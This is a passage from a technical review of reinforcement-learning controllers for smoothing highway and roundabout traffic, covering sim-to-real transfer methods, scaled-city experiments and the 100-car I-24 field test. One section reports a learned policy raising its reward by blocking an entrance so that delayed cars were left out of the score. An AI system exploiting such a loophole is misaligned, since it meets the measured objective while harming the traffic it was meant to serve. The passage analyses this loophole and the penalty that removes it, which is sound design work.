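With delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, a policy must keep k below about 2.0 to stay stable throughout the range. If the real delay is 0.2 seconds, a k of almost 7.9 would still be stable, so the policy may react more slowly than it needs to. The method assumes that the range includes the real system, or something similar enough. A very wide range also carries a risk because, as Da and colleagues note, heavy randomisation can destabilise training. Some methods therefore widen the range gradually as the policy improves.

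*Adversarial training* replaces chance with an opponent. A second policy chooses disturbances d within fixed limits, and it earns reward when the first policy loses it:

maximise over π, minimise over d: J(π, d)

The opponent can find harmful combinations of disturbances that random draws would rarely produce, but it can only use disturbances that its designer allows. If it can alter speed readings but not delay the brakes, the policy may never learn to handle late braking.

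*Adaptation after deployment* keeps adjusting the policy, or its estimate of the hardware, as real data arrive. It can track wear and temperature changes that earlier measurements could not capture. However, the initial policy must control the hardware safely enough to collect those data.

### A roundabout at 1:25 scale

*Simulation to Scaled City* tested a simple form of randomisation on a roundabout in the University of Delaware's 1:25-scale city. A group of four cars enters from the west and makes a U-turn, while a group of three enters from the north. Both groups leave by the western exit, so their paths conflict. One neural network sets the acceleration of each group's lead car. The other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, and cars entering from the north yield to traffic already on the roundabout.

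The researchers trained two policies in simulation, one without noise and the other with Gaussian noise added to every observation and action. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. The observations were scaled to between −1 and 1, so this corresponded to 1.5 metres per second for speeds and about 44 metres for the positions of the automated cars, in the simulator's full-size units. For actions, it corresponded to 0.1 metres per second squared.

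Both policies learned to meter the traffic, meaning that the western leader slowed down so that the northern group could merge first. They finished training with almost identical rewards, so their scores in the simulator gave no reason to prefer either. Without further training, the researchers then ran both on the scaled city and compared them with a baseline in which the Intelligent Driver Model controlled all seven cars:

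| Controller of the two leaders | Average time (s) | Maximum time (s) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no learned policy | 15.71 | 23.99 | 0.26 |
| Policy trained without noise | 15.68 | 20.62 | 0.22 |
| Policy trained with noise | 14.81 | 18.68 | 0.23 |

The noise-trained policy cut the average time by nearly 6 per cent and the longest time by 22 per cent. The policy trained without noise left the average time almost unchanged and caused collisions, including pile-ups. It often mistimed the merge, so that northern cars split the western group in two, or it slowed the western group too much.

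Average speed fell under both policies, even though travel times were shorter. This can happen if some cars save much more time than others. Suppose two cars each drive 4 metres, one in 10 seconds and the other in 20. Their average time is 15 seconds, and the average of their speeds, 0.40 and 0.20 metres per second, is 0.30. If both then take 14 seconds, the average time is shorter, but the average speed is only about 0.29. Metering shortened the slowest trips most, so it may have had this effect at the roundabout.

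The advantage over the baseline rests on very little data. The figures for each learned policy are averages over three trials, while the baseline's come from a single trial, in which one badly timed merge could have lengthened the maximum time used to calculate the 22 per cent improvement. The researchers acknowledge that their test was limited, because the cars started from fixed positions in a fixed order and the trials were mostly deterministic. Three such trials provide little evidence of how the policy would handle groups that arrive a few seconds earlier or later.

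The collisions are stronger evidence that the policy trained without noise did not transfer. But the researchers did not test noisy actions and noisy observations separately, so the experiment does not show which helped. They suggest that noisy actions trained the policy not to rely on an exact response from the car, and that noisy observations exposed it to more situations. The noise is unlikely to have helped by imitating sensor error, because the laboratory's tracking cameras locate each car to within a millimetre. It probably prepared the policy for other differences between the simulation and the laboratory, such as delay and friction, or made the policy more cautious.

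### How blocking an entrance raised the score

While designing the reward, the researchers found that a policy could improve its score by keeping cars out of the simulation. The main part of their reward compares the speed vᵢ of each of the n cars in the system with a top speed v_max of 15 metres per second:

r = 1 − √(Σ(vᵢ − v_max)²) / (v_max√n)

An automated car blocked one entrance, which let traffic on the other route drive very fast. The cars held up behind it had not yet entered the simulation, so their delay did not lower the score.

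A hypothetical example shows the size of the incentive to block. If all seven cars drive at 6 metres per second, the formula gives 0.40. If the northern leader instead stops at its entrance and keeps its two followers out, while the four western cars drive at 15 metres per second, the formula leaves out the two followers and gives 0.55. Including them at zero speed would lower the score to 0.35, which is less than the 0.40 for letting all seven cars drive.

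This opportunity exists because the road is open, so the policy can influence which cars the average includes. The highway policies that held traffic back at the entrance did the same. On a ring, the number of cars is fixed, and a stopped car soon delays others that also count toward the reward.

The researchers added penalties of 1.5 for each stationary car and 1 for each car at or below 0.3 metres per second. A stationary car incurs both, or 2.5 per time step, while the speed term cannot exceed 1. This removes the incentive for a complete stop, but the reward still doesn't include the queue. A car moving at 0.4 metres per second incurs neither penalty, though it covers only 24 metres a minute. Counting each car's delay from the moment it tries to enter would address the cause more directly.

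*Physical AI* would class this as an objective gap, in which a policy can succeed in simulation without achieving real success, and it recommends checking simulated successes against physical outcomes. Better friction values or noisier sensors would not have removed the loophole. In the scaled city, cars waiting at an entrance are real objects, and the researchers included the entrances in the area where they measured travel times. A policy that blocked an entrance there would have increased the travel times it was meant to reduce.

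### Random noise against an opponent

Many of the same researchers repeated the roundabout test with more trials. Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, trained one policy without noise, three with Gaussian noise and three against an adversary. The noise or the adversary altered the actions, the observations ("state") or both. In the laboratory, they varied the number of cars in each group and released the groups with random delays of up to four seconds:

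| Training | Trials | Average time (s) | Time saved (%) | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no learned policy | 47 | 23.6 | – | 0 |
| No noise | 32 | 22.8 | 3.5 | 0 |
| Gaussian, action | 37 | 23.1 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Gaussian, state | 18 | 23.0 | 2.6 | 0 |
| Gaussian, both | 26 | 25.8 | −9.2 | 0 |
| Adversary, action | 23 | 22.1 | 6.4 | 0 |
| Adversary, state | 26 | 21.4 | 9.6 | 10 |
| Adversary, both | 29 | 22.1 | 6.3 | 0 |

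Training with Gaussian noise on both observations and actions was the method that succeeded in the first experiment, but here it produced the slowest traffic because the western leader metered far too strongly. The policy trained without noise did better than all three trained with Gaussian noise and had no crashes.

One likely reason for the reversal is that the action noise was stronger, with a standard deviation of 0.5, five times as large as before. The training algorithm, the braking limit and the reward had also changed, so we cannot tell from the two studies which change mattered. Together they show that the benefit of random noise depends on its settings, and that a designer cannot find the right settings from the simulator's score alone.

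The controller trained against an adversary saved the most time, but the comparison with Gaussian noise was not quite equal. Chalaki and colleagues capped the adversary's changes to the actions at 0.1, while Gaussian noise often exceeded 0.5. Part of the adversarial controller's advantage may therefore come from smaller disturbances during training. A fairer test would match the disturbances in both methods, for example by average size.

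The policy trained against an adversary that altered only observations was the fastest, but it had ten crashes in 26 trials, all between the two automated cars. During training, the cars always carried out its commands exactly, so it may have learned to accelerate into gaps that a real car, which responds late, could not reach in time. When the training also included disturbances to the actions, the policy had no crashes in 29 trials, and its average travel time was less than a second longer. That result is still compatible with a crash rate of up to about 10 per cent.

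The differences in average time are less certain. Each row describes one trained policy, and the researchers drew new group sizes for every trial, so some policies may have faced shorter groups than others. Using the same draws for every controller would have removed this source of error without adding trials.

### Spending a limited number of hardware runs

Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, compared measurement with randomisation directly. Their "real" system was a second simulator, a pendulum with a mass of 2.0 and a length of 1.5, and they hid both values from the training program. An engineer without measurements would have assumed 1.0 for both. They used between 0 and 50 runs of the hidden pendulum to estimate the two values, then trained policies either at the estimate or in a band of up to 50 per cent around it. They tested 25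 combinations of these settings with ten random seeds each, for a total of 250 policies.

The scores are negative costs, so higher is better:

| Runs used for measurement | Training settings | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assumed values | −771 |
| 0 | Randomised over the whole plausible range | −749 |
| 5 | Estimated values | about −420 |
| 10 | Estimated values | −344 |
| 50 | Estimated values | −337 |

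Ten runs gave 98 per cent of the improvement that fifty gave. Randomising over the whole plausible range helped very little, although that range included the true values, because the resulting policy had to work for every plausible pendulum and was mediocre on this one. Once any measurements were available, randomising within a band around the estimate lowered the score, by 165 to 198 points for the widest band.

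The estimates did not have to be exact. With 50 runs, their average distance from the true values was still 0.64, compared with 1.12 for the initial assumption. This is encouraging for hardware, where measurements are always imperfect.

The test strongly favours measurement, though, as Rizvi and Tomar acknowledge. The training simulator used the same equations as the hidden one, and only two numbers were unknown. On a real machine, the largest error may come from something the simulator omits, such as play in the gears, which no choice of mass or length can reproduce. The wide-range policies may also have needed more training than they received. The number of runs required is also specific to the task, and with twice the sensor noise, the estimate needed nearly 50 runs to settle.

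*GzDRL* (2026) seems to contradict this result. Its policies balanced an inverted pendulum on a simulated quadcopter. Varying mass, inertia and motor response by up to 10 per cent during training lowered the average training reward from 428 to 398. In 1,000 test episodes with varied settings, however, the policy trained with randomisation scored 643 and the one trained on fixed settings scored 440. The results differ because the quadcopter policies had to fly many slightly different machines, while the policies in the earlier result had to control only one pendulum. Randomisation is therefore more useful for a fleet of cars with different brakes than for one car that an engineer can measure.

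*AdaDexTrack* (2026), which trains a robot arm and hand to handle objects, combines the two methods. The researchers moved each joint back and forth, recorded its response and fitted the joint's stiffness and damping in the simulator. During training they randomised the dynamics, observations and actions, with a wider range for the objects' mass and friction. A robot keeps the same joints but may pick up many objects, so it makes sense to measure the joints precisely and leave more variation for the objects.

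### When a less detailed simulator transfers better

Even when a machine has been measured, its simulator does not have to reproduce all its physics. In *Rethinking Sim2Real*, Truong, Rudolph and colleagues (2022) trained navigation policies for legged robots in two kinds of simulation. The detailed kind calculated the forces on the robot's legs 240 times a second. The simple kind ignored the legs and moved the whole robot once a second to wherever its commanded speed would take it.

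The policies were tested on Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, in an office lobby that was not part of training. Three policies of each type ran five routes each, for a total of 15 runs per type. The policies trained in the simple version of the Habitat simulator reached the goal every time. Those trained in its detailed version succeeded in 40 per cent of runs, and those trained in the detailed version of another simulator, iGibson, in about 67 per cent. The Habitat policies trained in the detailed version also came within 20 centimetres of an obstacle about 41 times per run, compared with three times for those trained in the simple version.

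Truong and colleagues give two reasons. The simple simulation was so much faster that its policies learned from about ten times as many steps in less than half the training time. Policies trained in detailed simulation also adapted to the particular way the simulated legs moved. When the researchers switched from one detailed simulator to the other, the success rate of policies for a smaller robot fell from about 50 to 22 per cent.

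The study does not separate these causes, because no policy trained in a detailed simulator had as much experience as those trained in simple ones. This hardly matters to an engineer with a fixed amount of computer time, but it matters for judging robustness, since policies from a detailed simulator might transfer just as well if the simulator were fast enough to give them as much experience.

The robot's built-in controller also made the task easier, because the policy only had to output a speed and a direction and the manufacturer's software moved the legs. Truong and colleagues expect tasks such as walking itself or handling objects with fingers to need detailed physics. A wave-smoothing policy that outputs only an acceleration is closer to the navigation case, if the car's own control system carries out the command reliably.

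The researchers improved the simple simulator further by recording 6,000 differences between the speed they commanded and the speed Spot reached, then adding random errors of that size during training. This raised a path-efficiency score from about 83 per cent to between 88 and 89 per cent. To obtain this gain, they needed to model only how the whole robot responded to commands, not its legs.

### Learning on the hardware

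In *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, Han and Feng (2026) let a policy become less cautious as it gathers data. A neural network summarises recent observations, actions and results in a short list of numbers, z, which describes the current environment. The policy, whose weights stay fixed, uses z to choose its actions. A second component predicts the distribution of future safety costs. The controller first judges an action by the high-cost end of that distribution, then moves towards the average as z becomes more accurate.

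With N real observations, and no extra caution, the expected safety cost is at most

d + L ε(N)

Here d is the limit used in training, ε(N) is the expected error in z, and L measures how strongly that error affects the cost. If d is 20, L is 10 and ε is 0.3, the cost could reach 23, so the cautious setting has to reduce it by at least 3. The proof assumes that the real environment lies within the range of training. The program also has to calculate the necessary caution from simulations, so an error shared by all of them could invalidate the guarantee.

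One of the tests was a car-following task with a safety-cost limit of 20. The "deployment" took place in 64 new simulated environments, not on a road. The oscillation ratio divides the variation in the automated car's speed by that of the car ahead, so a value below 1 means that the car damps waves:

| Method | Reward | Safety cost | Oscillation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed simulator settings | 284 | 31.0 | 0.50 |
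| Domain randomisation | 405 | 21.6 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial observations | 366 | 27.8 | 0.53 |
| Fixed safety margin (SPiDR) | 280 | 18.5 | 0.47 |
| Adaptive caution | 365 | 16.8 | 0.47 |

Domain randomisation earned the highest reward and exceeded the limit only slightly. Adaptive caution stayed within the limit and earned about 10 per cent less, although the rewards varied widely. Adversarial training on observations was unsafe, as it had been at the roundabout. This may be because the adversary in both studies could falsify what the policy observed but not how the car responded.

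Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, went further and changed the policy's weights on a physical robot arm. They first trained the policy in a widely randomised simulator, then continued on the arm with one target position at a time. Their method penalises safety violations separately from the task reward, and it adds a term that protects what the policy learned in simulation:

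(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(wᵢ − w̃ᵢ)²

Here w̃ᵢ is a weight at the end of simulation, wᵢ is its current value, and Fᵢ measures how strongly that weight influenced the policy's actions in simulation. Changing an important weight therefore incurs a large penalty, while other weights can adapt freely. The constant λ scales this penalty.

In a reaching task, policies that continued to learn from the task reward alone moved faster, overshot the target and hit the joint limits. They did not recover during the experiment. Adding the safety penalty prevented this, but the policy became worse at the other targets unless it also had the protective term. Only the full method improved the combined score across all targets, but it adapted more slowly when the target changed and sometimes avoided targets close to a joint limit.

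In a second task, the arm's success rate at grasping a box rose from 20 to 60 per cent after 100 practice attempts of up to 20 seconds each. The figures cover five training runs. If each policy was tested once, as the round percentages suggest, successes rose from one to three, which could easily be chance. The safety results are more convincing because reward-only learning failed for a clear reason, in both the realistic simulation and the physical arm. Josifovski and colleagues assume that later changes in the robot will stay within the range randomised in training, and their system cannot detect changes outside that range.

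None of these studies compares all four responses on the same hardware, so any ranking is provisional. For a machine that engineers can test beforehand, measuring its response to commands has the best support. It gave the largest gain in the pendulum study and improved the paths of a physical robot whose simulator was otherwise very simple. Moderate randomisation is a reasonable choice for whatever remains unknown or differs between machines, but the second roundabout experiment shows that randomisation can make a policy worse than no learned policy. Adversarial training performed better there, though only the versions that disturbed the actions avoided crashes. Continued learning is the natural response to a machine that changes with age, but so far the evidence supports it only with explicit safety limits.

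## Deployments on public highways

In November 2022, 100 cars with wave-smoothing controllers joined the morning rush hour on I-24 near Nashville. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the largest field test of automated cars for smoothing traffic up to 2023. Nearly all the cars used a learned policy. The policy could drive in public traffic, but the design of the test makes it hard to tell whether the policy improved that traffic.

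### One automated car on a physical ring

The highway test grew out of a much smaller one. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) repeated Sugiyama's ring experiment with one car that could control its own speed. Each run put 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track for 7 to 10 minutes. A trained driver steered the automated car throughout. Waves formed in every experiment while people controlled all the cars, and the researchers let the unsteady traffic continue for at least 45 seconds before the wave-smoothing began.

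The researchers designed the controllers by hand on the principle that a car holding the average speed of traffic covers the same distance in the same time as one that speeds up and slows down with the traffic wave, but brakes less.

One of the controllers, FollowerStopper, aims for a chosen speed U and slows down when the gap gets short. It uses three gap thresholds, x₁ < x₂ < x₃. If x is the gap and v is the speed of the car ahead (or U, if that is lower), the commanded speed is

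0, if x ≤ x₁

v(x − x₁)/(x₂ − x₁), if x₁ < x ≤ x₂

v + (U − v)(x − x₂)/(x₃ − x₂), if x₂ < x ≤ x₃

U, if x > x₃

Suppose U is 6.5 metres per second, the car ahead is travelling at 4, and the thresholds are 5, 6 and 8 metres (invented values). At a gap of 7 metres, the automated car drives at 5.25 metres per second, halfway between the two speeds. When it is closing in on the car ahead, all three thresholds increase, so it starts to slow down earlier.

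FollowerStopper needs someone to supply its target speed, U, and in the first experiment the researchers chose it by watching the traffic. In a second experiment, a trained human driver tried to hold a steady average speed without any automation. In a third, a controller called PI with saturation estimated the average speed from the car's own recent speeds. The stop-and-go waves died out in all three experiments. Compared with the periods when the waves were present, fuel use fell by up to 40 per cent and throughput rose by up to 15 per cent. Data loggers in the cars recorded the fuel use directly.

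Piccoli describes a run in which the wave reappeared after a person resumed control of the automated car's speed. The drivers, cars and track were the same, so the controller is by far the most likely cause of the change. The human-driver experiment also shows that the benefit comes from the style of driving, which a careful person can imitate.

It remained unclear whether the controller would work on a highway, where drivers can pass a car that hangs back or cut in ahead of it. Stern and colleagues told the other drivers in their experiment not to overtake and to catch up whenever a gap opened. These instructions kept people from smoothing the waves themselves, which made the controller's effect easier to detect, but they may also have made the initial traffic worse than usual.

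On the ring, the automated car also received feedback that it would not get on a highway, and a single target speed U suited the whole track. On a highway, the right speed changes from place to place and minute to minute, so the controller needs a forecast of the traffic ahead.

### Training against recorded traffic

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes how the highway team trained its policies on a simulated open road instead of a ring. An instrumented car first records its speed while a person drives it on I-24. In the simulator, the first car in a single lane follows the recorded speeds exactly. The automated car drives behind it, followed by 24 simulated drivers. These drivers use the Intelligent Driver Model, with settings that make waves grow at speeds below 18 metres per second.

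The recording is fixed, so the automated car cannot affect the car ahead. Training therefore cannot reward a policy for its effect on disturbances that travel round a loop, as training on a ring can. For the same reason, the I-24 test examined transfer from a simulator to a road, not from a ring to a highway.

Replay is also fast, at about 2,000 steps per second, whereas a full simulation of the highway would have to calculate the movements of thousands of cars. Lichtlé and colleagues trained on only four recordings, all with a mixture of high and low speeds, which they cut into 50-second pieces. They kept six others for testing.

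The policy takes as input the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. It also receives target speeds for the car's current position and for points 200, 500 and 1,000 metres ahead. These come from a *speed planner*, a program that smooths live data from the traffic-information company INRIX. The data give average speeds for road segments about half a mile long and arrive about three minutes late. At the wave speed on Sugiyama's ring, roughly 20 kilometres per hour, a wave travels a kilometre in that time. A jam shown a kilometre ahead may therefore already have reached the car.

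The reward at each step, slightly simplified, is

r = −0.06E − 0.02a² − 0.6I − 0.005h/v

E is the average rate of fuel use of the automated car and the 24 behind it, a is the automated car's acceleration, and h/v is its time gap. I is 1 if the gap is outside an allowed range and 0 otherwise. The last two terms discourage the car from saving fuel and driving smoothly by stopping or falling far behind. The penalty for a long gap is mild, though. A time gap of 4 seconds incurs the same penalty as an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared.

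Two fixed rules can override the policy. One makes the car accelerate if its gap to the car ahead exceeds 120 metres or 6 seconds, whichever is longer. The other makes it brake hard if it could hit the car ahead within 6 seconds, based on a deliberately exaggerated figure for its own speed. At 30 metres per second, for example, the calculation uses 35, so the car brakes if the gap falls to 30 metres when the car ahead is also travelling at 30 metres per second.

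### The simulated savings

Lichtlé and colleagues tested the policy in a line of 200 cars, 8 of them automated, which gives a penetration rate of 4 per cent. They measured the rise in miles per gallon for the whole line, compared with simulated human drivers alone. The last column below converts this rise into fuel saved per mile:

| Test recording | Rise in miles per gallon, no lane changes (%) | Rise with lane changes (%) | Fuel saved per mile with lane changes (%) |
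|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (mostly free flow) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 8.5 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 8.4 | 7.7 |
| 6 (many waves) | 20.0 | 15.4 | 13.3 |

Lichtlé and colleagues summarise these results as fuel savings of over 15 per cent on recordings with many waves, but that figure is the rise in miles per gallon, which is a larger percentage than the fall in fuel use. With lane changes, the policy cut fuel use by 13.3 per cent on the most favourable recording, and throughput fell by 5 per cent. Miles per gallon rose by an average of 9.2 per cent over all six recordings.

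The delayed traffic data contributed only a small part of the gain. Without lane changes, miles per gallon on the sixth recording rose by 20.0 per cent with the speed planner and 16.9 per cent without it. This is encouraging for real highways, where the data may be late or missing.

The gains also depended on how far the automated cars were allowed to fall behind the vehicle ahead. Longer gaps saved more fuel but usually lowered throughput. The same trade-off made some of the I-210 policies overcautious.

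### What a replay leaves out

Lichtlé and colleagues trained their controller without lane changes and added them only for testing, using a model fitted to I-24 data in which the chance of a cut-in depends on the gap and the speed of traffic. On the fifth recording, lane changes halved the gain. Training with cut-ins might have produced a different policy, as it did in the ring experiments of Kreidieh and colleagues.

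The fixed recording is a reasonable model of the car directly ahead, because drivers rarely respond to the car behind them, but it is a worse model of a jam further down the road. If automated cars hold traffic back for a minute, fewer cars reach the jam, and it may clear sooner. In a replay, the first car still brakes where the original driver did, so the results leave out any benefit from shortening the jam. The replay can also overstate the policy's performance, because it omits drivers who would overtake the automated car and add to the traffic ahead of it.

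The simulated road was flat, but the real one has a climb about a kilometre long, where cars use more fuel. The simulated drivers also all followed the same formula.

### A policy that presses buttons

Most of the cars on the highway did not use the policy behind those figures. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the system the team installed. The fleet included 97 Nissan Rogues, whose electronics did not accept acceleration commands from an outside computer, so the team built a circuit that imitates a driver pressing the buttons of the car's adaptive cruise control (ACC).

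The learned policy for these cars chooses a maximum speed and one of three following gaps, of about 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds. The manufacturer's cruise control accelerates and brakes the car. The policy has five inputs: the car's speed, the planner's target speed, the current settings for speed and gap, and whether the car detects another vehicle within about 80 metres. It does not receive the length of the gap or the speed of the car ahead.

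The simulated savings of Lichtlé and colleagues therefore do not predict what the Rogues would achieve. The simulated policy had more information and more direct control than the Rogues' controller. The team also fitted its model of adaptive cruise control to measurements from a Nissan Leaf and assumed that the model was close enough for the other cars in the fleet.

Lee and colleagues also limited the policy's requested speeds. The program first clips the requested speed to between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, then to between 20 and 73 mph. If the car has averaged 60 mph and the policy outputs 35 mph, the program sets 45 mph.

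In slow traffic, these limits prevent the policy from changing the speed setting. When the average speed is 15 miles per hour or less, the upper limit of v̄ + 5 is at most 20, and the second step raises any lower setting to 20. The setting is therefore always 20, and the policy can choose only the following gap. As a result, the cruise control mostly determined how the car drove in the slowest part of a stop-and-go wave, and the policy had more influence before the car reached the wave and after it left.

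A few cars instead accepted acceleration commands, for which the team prepared a hand-designed controller. It calculates three accelerations and uses the lowest:

acceleration = min(a_safe, a_target, a_MPC)

The controller has three parts. The first keeps the car slow enough to stop if the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. The second moves the speed towards the planner's target, and the third predicts what the car ahead will do next. Because the controller uses the lowest of their outputs, the second and third parts can make the car slower than the safety rule requires but never faster. Another program softens the response when a car cuts in at a safe distance. In one recorded case, a car cut in 65 metres ahead, and the program smoothed the braking for 2.9 seconds.

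These layers make road tests possible, but they also make the neural-network policy harder to evaluate. A week without a collision would mainly be evidence that the cruise control and the limits work. A policy that constantly requests dangerous speeds could look as safe as one that never does, so testers need a record of what the policy requested as well as what the car did.

### The 100-car test on I-24

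Before the test, Lee and colleagues compared 24 combinations in simulation, pairing each of two speed planners with each of 12 vehicle controllers. Five of the 12 were learned policies, six were versions of the hand-designed controller, and one was a simple rule that mostly followed the planner. They simulated a stop-and-go wave, a bottleneck and free-flowing traffic, and measured fuel economy, throughput and average speed. A learned controller gave the best balance of these measures. The speed planner they paired with it also had a learned component, so either the planner or the controller could be responsible for an effect on traffic.

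Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022) reports that the experiment ran from 14 to 18 November. The team hired more than 150 drivers, including students, security guards and delivery drivers. The first cars left at 6:00 each morning so that all 100 could be on the road by 7:30. Drivers followed assigned routes in assigned lanes for about two hours and switched on the special cruise control whenever they were in the right lane. If they engaged it off the highway, it worked like ordinary adaptive cruise control.

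The team first considered sending every car around the same loop, but used two overlapping routes because it worried that the queue at one exit would spill back onto the highway. The test cars also added to the traffic, so a fair comparison would need mornings on which the same 100 cars drove the same routes with the controllers off.

The researchers chose this highway for its cameras. I-24 MOTION, a measurement system that debuted during the test, has 276 cameras on roadside poles along about four miles of road. Software detects each vehicle and follows it from camera to camera. Ten computers share this work, and each tracks vehicles only within its own group of cameras, so every complete path has to be joined from at least ten pieces. A final step adjusts the paths so that their accelerations are smooth and physically possible.

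### How the researchers estimated fuel use

On the ring, instruments had recorded each car's fuel use. On the highway, the researchers calculated the fuel use of the whole traffic stream from its movement. Their formula for a vehicle's rate of fuel use is

f = max(β, C(v) + P(v)a + Q(v)a₊² + Z(v)θ)

Here v is the speed, a the acceleration and θ the slope of the road, and β is the lowest possible rate. The functions C, P, Q and Z differ between types of vehicle. a₊ equals a except in strong braking, when it is held at a lower limit. The researchers then split the road and the morning into boxes of 200 metres by 10 seconds, and divided the fuel used in each box by the distance vehicles drove in it.

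Lee and colleagues report that, on level roads, the formula agrees to within 4 per cent with the detailed vehicle software behind it. Because this does not show that the formula matches real cars, *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025) describes tests on a chassis dynamometer, a set of rollers on which a car can drive while standing still.

An accurate formula also needs accurate accelerations. A small error in a car's position can become a large error in its acceleration, which the formula then squares. Random errors would therefore make traffic look less efficient than it is, while too much smoothing would hide some of the fuel that drivers waste in waves. Two mornings can still be compared if the cameras and software perform equally well on both.

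### Two mornings compared

Lee and colleagues show maps of modelled fuel use for Wednesday 16 and Thursday 17 November. The controllers were active 38 per cent of the time on Wednesday and 78 per cent on Thursday. The share rose because the drivers had become more comfortable with the system and traffic information reached the cars more reliably. The increase is good evidence that the system had become practical to use, but not that it was beneficial, since the drivers had been told to keep the controllers on.

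Waves still travelled through the traffic on both days. The team had expected this, because the test cars were a small share of all vehicles. It reports no overall percentage saving, only that the cars may have helped. Two observations are the main evidence for a benefit.

A patch of high fuel use appeared at about 8:25 on Wednesday, between 5.0 and 6.5 kilometres along the measured road, where all the test cars had their controllers off. Thursday had no such group of inactive cars and no similarly large patch. But Wednesday's patch overlaps the uphill stretch between 5 and 6 kilometres, where cars use more fuel anyway. Drivers may also switch off an unfamiliar cruise control when traffic becomes difficult, so inactive controllers would appear in the worst traffic even if the controllers had no effect.

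The second observation is of a single wave at about 7:00 on Wednesday. Two cars with active controllers weakened it. It grew again as four inactive cars drove through it, then shrank when it met several active ones. This sequence resembles the ring run in which the wave returned after the controller was turned off, so it is better evidence than the difference between mornings. But the researchers picked this wave from many after seeing the data, and waves also grow and shrink without automated cars. A stronger analysis would apply the same measurement to every wave and every test car, active or not.

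Temple University quotes Benjamin Seibold, one of the project's leaders, as expecting much lower fuel use for all vehicles on the road, not only the automated ones. The published maps do not confirm this prediction, but they don't refute it either, because differences between two mornings could easily hide a saving of a few per cent.

### Why the effect is hard to attribute

The test lasted five days, which makes a small fuel saving hard to detect because traffic varies from day to day with weather, accidents and the number of people who drive to work. Suppose, with invented figures, that fuel use per kilometre varies between mornings with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, and that the controllers save 3 per cent. Researchers would then need about 44 mornings with the controllers on and another 44 with them off to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the saving at the 5 per cent significance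 level.

Switching the controllers on and off at random times within each morning would require fewer days, because both conditions would share the same weather and much of the same demand. Each period would have to be long enough for waves from the previous one to leave the road, and the analysis would have to exclude the first minutes after each switch. The November test did not randomize switching times.

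Researchers could also compare drivers just behind active test cars with drivers further away. This uses far more data than comparing whole mornings, but the two groups may differ for other reasons. The test cars kept to assigned lanes, and their controllers were more likely to be on at some times than others, so a driver behind a test car might use less fuel simply because that lane was moving more smoothly. Comparing active test cars with inactive ones in the same lane, place and traffic would reduce this bias, but would not remove the effect of test-car drivers choosing when to switch the controllers off.

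It is also hard to tell which part of the system produced the smoothing. The modular design let the team choose a controller using data from a test less than 24 hours earlier, so the software as well as the traffic may have differed between two mornings. Ordinary adaptive cruise control with a long following gap might have produced some of the same smoothing, so the baselines should include it and the simple rule from the simulations.

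Later work has improved traffic measurements more than the evidence about the 2022 test. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush-hour data from the same stretch of I-24, recorded from May to July 2024. It constructs more than 500,000 vehicle paths by releasing a virtual car into the recorded traffic every 4 seconds, then estimates how much emissions could fall if the waves were smoothed. This estimate is an upper limit on what a controller might achieve, not a measurement of what the 2022 cars did. The data could still help determine whether those cars changed the traffic, because they show how much ordinary mornings differ. No published study from 2025 or 2026 seems to compare randomly chosen periods with the cars' controllers on and off.

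### Learned speed limits on the same highway

Learned policies have also controlled traffic on I-24 through speed limits. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) and *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) describe systems in which several learned controllers set the limits along a road. Variable limits usually appear on electronic signs above the lanes and reach every driver who passes, whereas a wave-smoothing car directly affects only the traffic behind it. The effect of the limits depends on whether drivers obey them, so a simulator that assumes too much obedience would make any such policy look better than it is.

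Road authorities cannot let a neural network display arbitrary speed limits. The 2024 paper cites the federal manual on road signs and research on *invalid action masking*, which removes forbidden options before the policy chooses. For example, if a policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to limits of 40, 50 and 60 miles per hour, and a rule currently forbids 40, masking sets the first probability to zero and rescales the others to 0.6 and 0.4. Alternatively, a safety guard can check the policy's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary.

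The share of decisions that a guard leaves unchanged can be a misleading measure of how well such a policy runs. If masking has already removed most forbidden limits, the guard has little left to correct. Quiet periods also raise the share. On a road with three hours of congestion a day, a guard that replaces half of the decisions in those hours and none in the other 21 still leaves about 94 per cent unchanged. A policy that always displays the normal limit might never need correcting, even though it would do nothing for traffic.

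The 2025 paper uses a better test, assessing how effectively the signs warn drivers in advance from vehicle paths recorded by I-24 MOTION. This is closer to a traffic outcome than a count of accepted decisions, because a timely warning gives drivers a chance to slow down before they reach a queue. The test does not show that drivers slow down, or that crashes, travel times or fuel use fall. The I-24 MOTION cameras also cover only 4.2 miles of the corridor.

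Speed-limit signs have a practical advantage over a fleet of hired cars because they stay in place. A road authority could alternate a learned policy with a simple speed-threshold rule on randomly chosen weekdays, so that both systems face the same drivers and seasons. A trial of 88 mornings would take about four months.
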